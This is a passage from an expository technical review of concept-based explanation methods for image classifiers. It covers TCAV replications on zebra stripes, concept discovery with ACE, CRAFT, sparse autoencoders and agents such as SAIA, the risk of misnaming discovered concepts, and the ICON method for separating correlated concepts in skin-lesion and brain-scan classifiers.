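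An analyst who tested only the early layers might therefore miss a network's sensitivity to race, and one who tested only near the output might miss its dependence on texture. But this pattern does not hold in every network. *Best of both worlds* (2021) tested zebra concepts in four kinds of network and found that the deepest layers were the most suitable for TCAV in all of them. In a ResNet-50, the influence of stripes on predictions of tigers and leopards also appeared only near the output.

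Some of the increase near the output may come from how the score works. The gradients for different photographs of a class become more alike there, until they are identical in the last linear step. For this reason alone, a concept that raises the logit for 70% of photographs in a middle layer could raise it for 100% or 0% of them near the output. Comparing the average sensitivity across layers wouldn't solve the problem, because activations in different layers have different scales. Checking whether the scores of unrelated concepts also move towards 0% or 100% over the same layers would be more informative.

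### Zebras in later networks

Most attempts to repeat the original results have used zebras. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested the same three patterns in GoogLeNet and two later networks, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, using 50 images per concept and ten sets of 50 random images. The table shows the mean and, in brackets, the standard deviation of each pattern's TCAV score across layers.

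| Pattern | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.15) |
| Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.62 (0.10) |
| Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.47 (0.06) | 0.48 (0.13) |

Stripes scored higher than dots in all three networks, but clearly higher than zigzags only in GoogLeNet. In the other two, the difference between stripes and zigzags was tiny compared with the variation between layers. In one GoogLeNet layer, mixed4e, all the patterns scored high for zebras.

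This is a partial failure to replicate, but the two tests differed. Kim and colleagues used relative vectors for zebras, with the other patterns as negatives, while He and colleagues used random photographs as negatives. A zigzag consists of bent stripes, so vectors for "striped" and "zigzagged" fitted against random photographs probably overlap a lot, and both would then raise the zebra logit. A network could also reasonably respond to both patterns because a zebra's stripes bend and fork, although He and colleagues treat zigzags as irrelevant to zebras. Using a relative vector with only zigzagged pictures as negatives would test more directly whether straight stripes matter more than zigzags.

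He and colleagues instead compress the vectors from all layers, combine them into one, and translate the result back into a vector for each layer. This widens the lead of stripes over zigzags in GoogLeNet from 0.14 to 0.20, but both patterns then score 0.60 in ResNet50V2, and zigzags stay slightly ahead in MobileNetV2. The combined vectors give much steadier scores across layers, but their training penalizes differences between layers, so the steadiness is weak evidence that the scores are right.

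They also tested two other classes. "Cobwebbed" scored highest of three textures for spider webs in each network, and "honeycombed" scored highest for honeycombs. These are easy tests, because pictures chosen to illustrate "honeycombed" probably include actual honeycombs. In another experiment, He and colleagues used Brown and Kvinge's method to tamper with the example images for "dotted", which raised the score for dots on zebras at the layer mixed5a from 0.52 to 0.96. So the zebra result depends on untampered example images, even in the network where it is clearest.

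*Best of both worlds* tested the concepts "zebra", "stripes" and "horse" in versions of EfficientNet, MobileNet, ResNet and Inception. For the zebra class, "zebra" scored highest, as it should, followed by "stripes" and then "horse". Horses have roughly the same body as zebras, so this suggests that the coat matters more than the outline, which a comparison of stripes with dots can't show. The order was the same with a second version of the score, which adds up gradients at 100 points between a plain white image and the photograph. That version depends less on the gradient right around the photograph, which might be unusually small. The scores for dots and zigzags varied a lot between repetitions, which is another reason not to rely on a single high score for either.

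Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested the ladybug class, for which dots should matter most. In GoogLeNet's earlier layers, "polka-dotted" was more important for ladybugs than stripes or zigzags, so stripes don't rank first for every animal.

Newer networks appear mainly in studies of the method itself. Wenkmann and Garreau tested the three patterns for zebras in several networks, including ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, a vision transformer and CLIP. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text rather than from ImageNet's classes, so it has no zebra logit, and they instead used the similarity between a zebra photograph and the caption "a photo of a zebra". They measured how much the vectors and scores change with new random images, and found similar results in all these networks. The study is not evidence that CLIP recognizes zebras by their stripes.

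The same caution applies to the study by Aslam and colleagues, who tested stripes on zebras, lions, leopards and tigers. They report how well the layers agree, but agreement doesn't show that stripes matter, because two layers agree perfectly if both give stripes a score of 0. The table separates the studies that measured which concepts matter from those that measured only how steady the scores are.

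| Study | Networks tested with zebras or other animals | What the results measure |
|---|---|---|
| Schmalwasser and colleagues | GoogLeNet | Sensitivity to patterns |
| *Best of both worlds* | EfficientNet, MobileNet, ResNet, Inception | Sensitivity to stripes and other concepts |
| He and colleagues | GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 | Sensitivity, and its variation between layers |
| Nicolson and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, and its consistency between layers |
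| Wenkmann and Garreau | ResNet-50, MobileNetV3, vision transformer, CLIP and others | Variation between repetitions only |
| Aslam and colleagues | ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, Inception V3 | Agreement between layers, variation between repetitions |

### How well each finding holds up

Of the TCAV results supported by a second method, the link between arms and dumbbells has the best evidence, because synthesized images pointed to arms before anyone had collected pictures of them. The racial association with ping-pong balls has weaker outside support, a single sentence about misclassified photographs in which race and red clothing occur together. The basketball result is more convincing than either because it used matched photographs, but it did not come from TCAV.

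The links between "female" and aprons and between huskies and dogsleds are plausible but untested, and they rest on the original scores. Both lead to predictions about errors that someone could check with a few hundred photographs. The explanations involving babies in front of school buses and tomatoes next to cucumbers have even less support, because Kim and colleagues found them only after seeing the scores.

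The results depend on which rival concepts are tested. The fire engine result ranks red against only three other colours. The most widely repeated finding, that stripes matter for zebras, holds against dots in every network that He and colleagues tried, and against horses in the four kinds of network tested in *Best of both worlds*. Against zigzags, it holds clearly only in GoogLeNet. Someone who had tested only MobileNetV2, with random photographs as negatives, might have concluded that the network associates zebras with zigzags.

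## Finding concepts the analyst did not think of

A concept test scores only the concepts someone supplies, so comparing stripes, dots and zigzags can't reveal that a classifier recognizes zebras by the grass around them. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) point out that the list of possible concepts is endless and that people may choose the wrong ones. Their method gets candidate concepts from the network's activations instead. Other researchers ask a language model for suggestions.

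### Cutting up photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), looks for pieces that recur in photographs of one class. They applied it to 100 ImageNet classes in Inception V3, in four steps:

1. Take 50 training photographs of the class and cut each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The coarse cut is meant to capture whole objects, and the finer ones parts and textures.
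2. Resize each segment to fit the network's input, fill the rest of the frame with grey, and record the activations at a late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters by the distance between their activations, and keep the 40 segments nearest each cluster's centre. Drop clusters that come from only a few photographs or have too few members.
4. Use each remaining cluster as the positive examples for a concept vector, and compute its TCAV score.

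The cuts yield 145 segments per photograph, or 7,250 per class, and the third step keeps at most 1,000 per class. ACE therefore suits common features and will tend to miss a cue that appears in only a few pictures. It also finds only concepts that occupy a region of the image, so it would be poorly suited to discovering a diffuse link such as the one between "female" and aprons.

People find the clusters coherent. In a test, 30 participants looked at sets of six images and tried to pick the one that belonged to a different concept. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. They agreed less about what the clusters showed. When they described each cluster in a single word, an average of 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", which would lead to two different hypotheses.

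Surprisingly, players' jerseys scored higher than the ball for basketball, and the lights scored higher than the seats for carousels. Ghorbani and colleagues then checked 50 basketball training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them. But a cluster doesn't score high merely by being common. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, yet it was unimportant, while the "Police" lettering mattered.

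The basketball result means that jerseys raised the logit more consistently than the ball did, but not necessarily by a larger amount. The jersey segments may include some of the player's arms and shoulders. Given Stock and Cisse's evidence about race and basketball, it would be worth checking whether skin contributes to the score.

Besides scoring concepts, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, including zebra, the network classified more than 80% of these collages correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Apparently, the network can recognize a zebra from patches of its skin, without the outline of a horse or any grass. The patches also contain short hair and black-and-white contrast, so the result doesn't show that stripes alone are responsible. If the patches came from the training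 photographs used to discover the concepts, the network may also have partly memorized them.

ACE can return duplicate clusters, such as separate ones for wavy, calm and shiny sea, and its grey filling may affect the activations. Researchers still use it, and Schmalwasser and colleagues reran it on Inception V3 with their faster concept vectors.

### The astronaut and the shovel

ACE assigns every segment to a single cluster, although one segment can show both a shovel's blade and the snow under it. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lets a piece of an image contain several concepts in different amounts. It takes crops from images that the network assigned to the class, including those it misclassified. Using crops avoids the grey filling. For each crop, it averages each of the layer's measurements over all positions, so grass at the top of a picture counts the same as grass at the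 bottom.

The averaged activations form a table A with one row per crop. CRAFT then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that minimize

½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with no negative entries in U or W.

Each column of W is a concept's pattern of activations, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Suppose "blade" has the pattern (2, 0, 1) and "snow" has the pattern (0, 3, 1). A crop with activations (4, 3, 3) is then two parts blade and one part snow. Since no entry in U or W can be negative, concepts can't cancel each other out. If a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT splits it into simpler ones by repeating the process at an earlier layer, using the 10% of crops that contain the most of it.

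To measure importance, Fel and colleagues multiply each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1 and see how much the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is

average of Var(output | all other multipliers fixed) / Var(output).

If the shovel logit were 3M₁ + M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers for two concepts, the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. Unlike a TCAV score, the index reflects the size of an effect. It does not show the direction, so −3M₁ + M₂ would give the same indices. In tests on more than 100,000 images, adding or removing concepts in order of this index changed the output faster than doing so in order of TCAV score.

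Fel and colleagues' best-known example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The two most influential concepts in CRAFT's analysis were what they call "dirt", which is common in pictures of shovels, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow. They suggest that the network mistook the astronaut's trousers for ski pants.

This is a good hypothesis. If it is right, people in ski pants should raise the shovel score even when there is no shovel. But the explanation came after the result, as did the idea that tomatoes might explain the link between red and cucumbers. Someone else might have called the same crops "padded legs".

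Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier. Participants studied some of its predictions together with explanations, then guessed its answers on new images. The table shows their accuracy divided by that of people who saw no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped.

| Task | Best heatmap method | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
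| Kinds of leaves | 1.13 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Red fox or kit fox | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Discovered concepts were very useful for exposing the biased classifier. In the fox task, which tested whether people could understand complex failures, participants did worse with either method's concepts than with no explanation.

### Suppressing a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that translates a list of activations into a longer list, in which most entries are ideally zero. The entries are called features. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained such networks on the activations that vision transformers compute for single image patches. For a patch with activations x, the features f and the reconstruction x̂ are

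f = ReLU(W₁(x − c) + b) and x̂ = W₂f + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the layer, like a concept vector, but nobody had to define it with example images. In one case, Stevens and colleagues trained 24,576 features, or 32 for every activation.

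An analyst can also edit a feature. To change feature k from f to f′, the analyst adds (f′ − f)w to the activations, where w is that feature's column of W₂, and runs the rest of the network as usual. Stevens and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a blue jay, using a bird classifier built on CLIP. They selected the wing, looked at other pictures that strongly activated a feature found there, and hypothesized that the feature represented blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage.

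They ran a similar test on DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without text. Suppressing a "sand" feature changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water", and left the other patches largely unaffected. Both edits had the effect suggested by the feature's name. But these are individual demonstrations, and a success rate over hundreds of birds and features would be more convincing.

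*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same idea to seven ImageNet classes with misleading cues that earlier work had already reported. It traces which features led to a prediction, identifies the one for the misleading cue, such as graffiti, and removes that feature to make the network depend less on the cue. This shows that the method can recover a known problem, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

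Edits don't always work. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports mixed success in steering a radiology model with automatically named features. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), Gu, Beattie and colleagues found that edits changed the intended feature in the intended direction 64% of the time for features of single patches and 87% of the time for features of the whole image.

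Gu and colleagues also turn the edited activations back into a picture to show what changed. The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have represented the tail's pose or a bird in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white in the reconstructed picture. Such pictures help people choose between interpretations of a feature, although they also depend on the program that generates them.

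### Starting from words

The methods so far find a group of images that a person must then name. *ConEx* starts with names, which it gets by having the language model GPT-4o list visual attributes of each class. A segmentation program then looks for the matching regions in photographs. *ConEx* keeps an attribute if the program finds it in at least 15% of the class's images and the regions meet a threshold for how well they cover the object. This produced 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. Each concept's regions serve as its positive examples, and regions showing other concepts serve as negatives.

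In a study, 58 participants saw a concept highlighted in a test image and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with *ConEx* and 58% of the time with ACE. The *ConEx* concepts were therefore easier to recognize, but the network doesn't necessarily use the concepts that people recognize. The coverage threshold favours parts of the object, so it may discard the background cues that an auditor most wants to find. *ConEx* also warns that the model proposing the attributes could pass on its social biases.

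A language model can run experiments as well as propose concepts. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented an early example, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), in 2024. The survey *Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) lists finding a network's failure modes among MAIA's uses. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, SAIA, which also checks its conclusions.

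SAIA receives a classifier and a class, such as "teddy bear". It can look up the highest-scoring images in a dataset, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the classifier's score for each. It proposes an attribute, tests it and revises it until it reaches a conclusion. A separate copy of SAIA's language model then uses only the description of that conclusion to write prompts for two new sets of images, both showing the object but only one showing the attribute. If the classifier's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA starts another round.

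In the teddy bear example, SAIA first concluded that the classifier scored bears higher in "educational settings". In the new images, bears with a child playing with them scored highest, so SAIA changed the attribute to "child interaction". A person looking only at the original high-scoring pictures might easily have stopped at the first answer.

To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers with 18 types of known reliance, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. SAIA's descriptions improved with further rounds and were better than those of agents that didn't check themselves. But each classifier combines an object detector and an attribute detector using a simple rule. A trained network is unlikely to follow a rule that is so easy to state in a sentence, and explanations have failed to reveal shortcuts that researchers planted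 in trained networks.

SAIA also found concepts that networks relied on when nobody had modified them for the test. CLIP recognized teachers partly by their classrooms, and YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks could matter for safety, since people also cross the road elsewhere.

SAIA can try up to ten rounds, though most runs stop after two to four, and each extra round raises the chance that a worthless hypothesis passes. If each worthless hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing its check, the chance that at least one of ten would pass would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A final test on a separate set of images, after the agent stops revising, would guard against this. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) instead uses one agent to find features and another to explain them, but it studies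 language models.

### How a name goes wrong

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders group images using the network's activations, and a person or a language model then names each group. The concept hypothesis depends on that name, so if the name is wrong, the scores support a different hypothesis.

For example, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026), in *Why Fake?*, split the activations of a deepfake detector, a network that distinguishes real faces from manipulated ones, into 16 concepts. They named the concepts by comparing them with parts of the face, measuring their effect on the two classes, and looking at the five images that activated each one most. The table shows how often three of the concepts were active in test images of real faces and of faces altered by four different programs.

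| Name given to the concept | Real | DeepFakes | FaceSwap | Face2Face | NeuralTextures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real nose | 92% | 5% | 14% | 4% | 84% |
| Fake nose | 1% | 91% | 61% | 11% | 3% |
| Fake forehead | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

"Fake nose" is a reasonable name for the concept in images from DeepFakes and FaceSwap, but the concept is almost absent from the other two kinds of fake. Most of the NeuralTextures fakes have a "real nose". A name such as "nose altered by a face-swapping program" would be more accurate, and a court or a newspaper could see from it that the detector may need other evidence for other kinds of manipulation.

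"Fake forehead" is a worse name. The concept is active in almost every image, real or fake, and Vanian and colleagues found that it has a negligible effect on the prediction. It also overlaps much more with hair than with skin. Another concept was never active in any image, yet its sensitivity score for the class "real" was 0.98, as high as that of a concept they named for the upper nose. So a direction can strongly affect the logit even if it corresponds to nothing in the photographs.

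In their editing experiments, they replaced all the concept amounts in one image with those from another, and the prediction matched the second image 87% of the time. They also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding and removing selected concepts. These results are good evidence that the directions control the output, but they don't show whether the names are right, because the results would be the same if the concepts were numbered instead of named. A comparison with 16 random directions would show how much of the success depends on having found the right ones.

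Stevens and colleagues found a "Brazil" feature in CLIP that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement at Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2 and found a feature that was also active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps. If they had looked only at the Brazilian pictures, they would probably have misnamed this feature and concluded that both networks recognize Brazil.

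Two studies measured how informative short descriptions of features are. In one, Gu and colleagues gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, a description of a feature and two new photographs that were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. They asked which photograph activated the feature more. When the descriptions were based on the images that activated the feature most, the language model was right 59% to 63% of the time for birds and cars and 71% to 74% of the time for ImageNet. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

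Seeing examples helped more than reading a description. For one set of bird photographs, accuracy was 63% with the description alone, 66% with highly active images, 73% with inactive ones added, and 75% with edited reconstructions as well. Inactive images are useful because they show what does not activate the feature. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) had already used the least active images in this way.

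Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set a harder task. A language model named a feature using captions of five images, then predicted how active the feature would be in each part of ten others. Across 27 combinations of networks, datasets and autoencoders, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The captions lose some visual detail, so not all of the error comes from the names. On two of the features, "branches" and "water", people did somewhat worse than the model.

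Choosing an autoencoder that does well on standard measures would not avoid the problem either. Chiaburu and colleagues found that none of these measures, including reconstruction quality, correlated strongly with how well the names predicted activity.

### Testing the name on new images

Suppose an analyst finds a cluster, calls it "jersey", and uses the same cluster to test whether jerseys raise the basketball logit. The test is circular because the score would be the same if the analyst had called the cluster "athletes". The vector comes from the cluster's segments, so it includes anything the segments share, such as skin, shiny fabric or gym lighting.

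The score is also likely to be too high, because the analyst picked the cluster for its score. Suppose 25 clusters have no real effect and their scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score would average about 0.70, but the same cluster would average 0.5 if the analyst measured it again with new examples and new photographs. Repeating the search for 100 classes also means running thousands of tests, some of which will produce false alarms.

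To fix this, the analyst should treat the name as a guess and test it with new images. Someone who hasn't seen the cluster should collect examples using only the word "jersey", including jerseys on hangers and in shop catalogues. The negative examples could show other sports clothing, or bare arms if skin is the main alternative explanation. The analyst then fits a new vector and computes the score on basketball photographs that weren't used to find the cluster and, ideally, weren't used to train the network either.

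Existing studies do parts of this. Ghorbani and colleagues checked the importance of their clusters on 1,000 validation images. Removing the five most important concepts caused the network to misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This addresses the selection problem, but it doesn't test whether a cluster's name fits, because they assigned segments to concepts by comparing the segments' activations with the cluster's. *ConEx* sets aside 20% of its segments for testing, but the same segmentation program produces both sets, so any consistent error will appear in both. SAIA comes closest, because it generates its test images from the description alone.

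Scoring the cluster's original vector on the new photographs is also worthwhile. If neither vector has a consistent effect, the discovery was probably a fluke. If both raise the logit, the result supports the claim that the prediction is sensitive to "jersey". If only the original vector does, the network is responding to something real that the name doesn't capture. In that case, the analyst can compare the cluster with images that barely activate it, choose a more precise name, and collect another set of examples.

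## Ruling out concepts that are only correlated with the real cause

Collecting new example images helps protect against misnaming a cluster, but it doesn't separate concepts that usually appear together. Most pictures of jerseys show athletes, no matter who collects them, so a classifier that responded to athletes but not to jerseys could still produce a high TCAV score for "jersey".

### How an ignored concept scores high

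Suppose that adding red to a picture shifts a layer's activations by r, and adding a triangle shifts them by t. Triangles appear in a fraction p⁺ of the positive examples for "red" and a fraction p⁻ of the negatives. If the two shifts simply add up, the difference of means for "red" is

v = r + (p⁺ − p⁻)t.

If the class logit ignores red, its gradient g satisfies g · r = 0, so the sensitivity to "red" is

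S = g · v = (p⁺ − p⁻)(g · t).

This is positive whenever triangles raise the logit and are more common among the positives. Because TCAV counts only signs, the score could be 1.0 even if triangles appear in 60% of the positives and 50% of the negatives, although with such a small imbalance, noise in the vector would make the sign less consistent.

A concept can also be correlated with the class itself in the example images. If most pictures with a ruler show melanomas, the "ruler" vector also includes whatever the network uses to recognize a melanoma.

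Sometimes the overlap comes from the network itself. Training might teach it to respond to red partly as it responds to triangles, so that r itself points partly along t. Then g · r is positive and painting an object red would raise the logit, so a high score is not a false alarm. It is a false alarm if the overlap comes from the example images instead. The similarity between the two vectors isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

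### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector entangled with a second concept if every image showing the second concept has a larger dot product with the vector than every image without it. They studied entanglement with a simple version of Elements, their artificial dataset, which has three colours, four shapes and three textures. They trained one network on each of three datasets:

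- In E1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In E2, only triangles are red, but triangles can also be blue or green.
- In E3, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in E1 and a small positive similarity in E2. In E3, they were almost as similar to each other as vectors from repeated fits of the same concept.

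Nicolson and colleagues then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. Only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers with E1, but "red" also did with E2. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 images containing striped triangles in E2's 5,000-image test set. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network is unlikely to use red, and that the overlap between the vectors made the score misleading.

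A network that needed red would miss blue and green striped triangles, and this one missed nothing. That is good evidence that red isn't necessary if many of the 2,374 images contain no red striped triangle, but Nicolson and colleagues don't report how many lack one. It is weak evidence that red has no effect, because everything red in E2 is a triangle. A network could therefore follow the rule "striped, and either triangular or red" without making a mistake. Such a rule is plausible because readouts detected colours easily at every layer but did worse on shapes in an early one.

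The example images are a better reason to distrust the score. Each positive example for "red" contains four red objects whose shapes occur in the dataset. In E2, these are all triangles, while the negatives are random images with a mixture of shapes. The "red" vector would therefore encode triangles as well as red, whatever the network had learned.

Using blue and green triangles as negatives would cancel out the shape. To test whether red matters on its own, one could show the network red striped squares, which E2 does not contain, and check whether the logit for "striped triangles" rises.

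### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane and colleagues blame such errors on testing one concept at a time. A readout or concept vector fitted in isolation absorbs the effects of anything correlated with the concept, including the label the network should predict. Separate scores also can't show whether the list of concepts leaves out something important, and they are hard to compare between layers or between yes-or-no concepts and continuous ones such as age.

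Their alternative, Independent Canonical Concepts (ICON), divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the concepts, the outcome and an unexplained share. It needs a set of audit images with a label for every concept, and works as follows:

1. Rescale each activation, each concept and the outcome to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the activations, h, and a weighted sum of the concepts and outcome, c, that have the largest possible covariance. Subtract what they account for and repeat, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1%. This technique is called partial least squares.
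3. For each h, rank the concepts and the outcome by their weights in c, and add them to a regression in that order. Each one gets only the variance that the earlier ones haven't already explained.
4. Add up each concept's variance over all the pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

For example, suppose h has a correlation of 0.8 with a microscope artefact and 0.48 with a timestamp, and the two artefacts have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Tested separately, they explain 64% (0.8²) and 23% (0.48²) of the variance of h. ICON takes the microscope first and attributes 64% of the variance to it. It then attributes none to the timestamp, because the timestamp's correlation with the microscope fully accounts for its correlation with h (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48).

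### Tests with a known answer

To test ICON, Rane and colleagues generated artificial images with a program that let them decide what causes what. Of 100 concepts, 15 changed the image. Another 60 had no effect on it but could be correlated with one of the 15, with a correlation of up to 0.6. A concept's true importance was the share of a layer's variance that came from changing the concept in the program. The error was half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means complete disagreement.

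The table gives median errors over 90 networks, using 500 images and 30 concepts per audit. It also shows how much of the true importance belonged to concepts that were visible in the image but irrelevant to the outcome.

| Layer | ICON's error | Best rival's error | True share of irrelevant visible concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 | 72–84% |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 | 32–46% |
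| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1–2% |

ICON was much better than linear readouts at ignoring concepts that were only correlated with the real cause. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear readouts assigned to these concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned grew by a factor of at most 1.2. ICON's error levelled off after about 250 images. Partial R², the closest competing method, measures the drop in explained variance when one concept is left out of a regression on all of them. It needed about 5,000 images to match ICON one layer before the logit.

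The comparison is a little unfair to readouts and TCAV, which don't try to estimate shares of variance, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge. A bigger limitation, shown in the last column, is that ICON is no better than partial R² at the logit, where a concept's share of the variance is most informative about the prediction. ICON's advantage is at the hidden layers, where much of the variance has nothing to do with the prediction.

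Rane and colleagues also trained ten skin-lesion classifiers, pasting a microscope artefact into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma training images. When they audited all ten on the same images, the artefact's share of the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. These shares of the logits, like the others for skin images below, leave out the unexplained variance.

They then audited the classifier trained on images without the artefact, using test images in which the correlation between microscope and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always gave the microscope a share of less than 1% in the last two layers. The linear readout gave it up to 12%, more than twice an even share among the 18 concepts and diagnoses. TCAV scores also stayed high, whether the vector came from a readout or a difference of means.

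Results were similar for a second artefact, a timestamp that none of the classifiers had been trained on. Although its correlation with the microscope reached 0.95 in the audit images, ICON gave it less than 1%. TCAV with the usual vector gave it from 0.5% to 11%.

In both tests, Rane and colleagues assume that an artefact's true share is zero if the network never saw it in training. But an unfamiliar artefact can still change a prediction, for example by hiding part of the skin. They had pasted in the artefacts themselves, so they could have checked for this by comparing the logits for each picture with and without the artefact.

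### Binge drinking and brain age

Rane and colleagues also audited two networks for brain scans, using 30 concepts such as sex, income and scanner settings. One network distinguished middle-aged and older binge drinkers from people who never binge with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the largest share of the logit to sex, about 40% in the training run they show, and almost none to binge drinking itself. The linear readout also ranked sex highly, but it ranked binge drinking, body mass index and past addiction highly too.

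The network's accuracy is consistent with ICON's result. The correlation between sex and binge drinking was 0.23 in these data. Two evenly split yes-or-no variables with correlation r agree in (1 + r)/2 of cases, so guessing from sex alone would be right about 61.5% of the time. When Rane and colleagues retrained the network on data without this correlation, its accuracy fell to 53.3%. Sex probably explains most of the original performance, though a weak signal of drinking may remain.

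The other network estimated a person's age with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed 77% of the variance in the network's predictions to actual age and left 22% unexplained, while the linear readout gave high scores to many other concepts. Rane and colleagues took each method's five highest-ranked concepts besides age, eight different concepts in total, and tested them in two ways.

In one test, researchers selected people so that a concept no longer correlated with age, and checked whether the network's error grew. In the other, they used age and the other seven concepts to predict both the concept and the network's output, then checked whether the parts these predictions missed were still correlated.

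| Concept | ICON share | Readout score | Change in error (years) | Significant link beyond age and the other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan date | 0.4% | 0.001 | not possible | yes |
| Reaction time | 0.1% | 0.082 | +0.010 | yes |
| Alcohol use | 0.1% | 0.007 | −0.031 | yes |
| Scanner table position | 0.1% | 0.000 | −0.069 | no |
| Blood pressure | 0.1% | 0.072 | +0.038 | no |
| Household income | 0.0% | 0.072 | +0.024 | no |
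| Sex | 0.0% | 0.108 | −0.002 | no |
| Employment status | 0.0% | 0.360 | not possible | no |

None of the changes in error was significant. The three concepts with significant links are the three that ICON ranked highest, which is impressive given their small shares. However, the selection test was impossible for employment status, the most suspect concept in the readout, because the youngest groups included no retired people. A link beyond age also isn't necessarily a shortcut. Heavy drinking, for example, could change the brain in ways that make it look older.

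### When ICON misleads

A concept's share of the variance in a hidden layer can differ greatly from its effect on the output. In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a small network learned to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard, and got both right on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network used both in the same way. The two features were equally important by the definition in the original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines a feature's computational role as its contribution to the output once the network has computed it.

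Lampinen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the order of learning, since the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first. ICON would presumably show the same gap, so a complicated shortcut could look minor at a hidden layer. A concept that doesn't affect the logit can also look important. If nine of a layer's ten activations track brightness and one tracks stripes, brightness accounts for 90% of the variance even if the logit depends only on stripes.

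Computing the shares at the logit avoids this problem, but rare concepts still look unimportant. Suppose 1% of the audit images contain a ruler, which adds 2 to a logit that otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. The ruler then accounts for only about 4% of the logit's variance, although it could easily change the diagnosis for the patients whose images contain one.

Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor can also hide a shortcut. Suppose the logit is m + 0.9a, where m is melanoma and a is the microscope artefact, both rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation in the audit images is 0.9, ICON gives melanoma 95.5% and the artefact 4.5%. If they are uncorrelated, the shares are 55% and 45%. The network is the same in both cases, and the artefact affects its logit almost as much as melanoma does. In the correlated images, sampling noise could also reverse the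 ranking and give the artefact nearly the entire share.

Rane and colleagues don't report using highly correlated images to test ICON on a classifier that relies on the microscope. They measured growing reliance with images in which the microscope's correlation with melanoma was only 0.30, and used the highly correlated images for the classifier trained without it. ICON's low rate of false alarms is therefore better established than its ability to find a shortcut in highly correlated data.

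ICON also fits only linear relationships. At the hidden layers of the skin classifiers, it left about 80% or more of the variance unexplained, which could reflect missing concepts, nonlinear encoding or both. Rane and colleagues recommend following up ICON's results with other tests.

### Checks for correlated suspects

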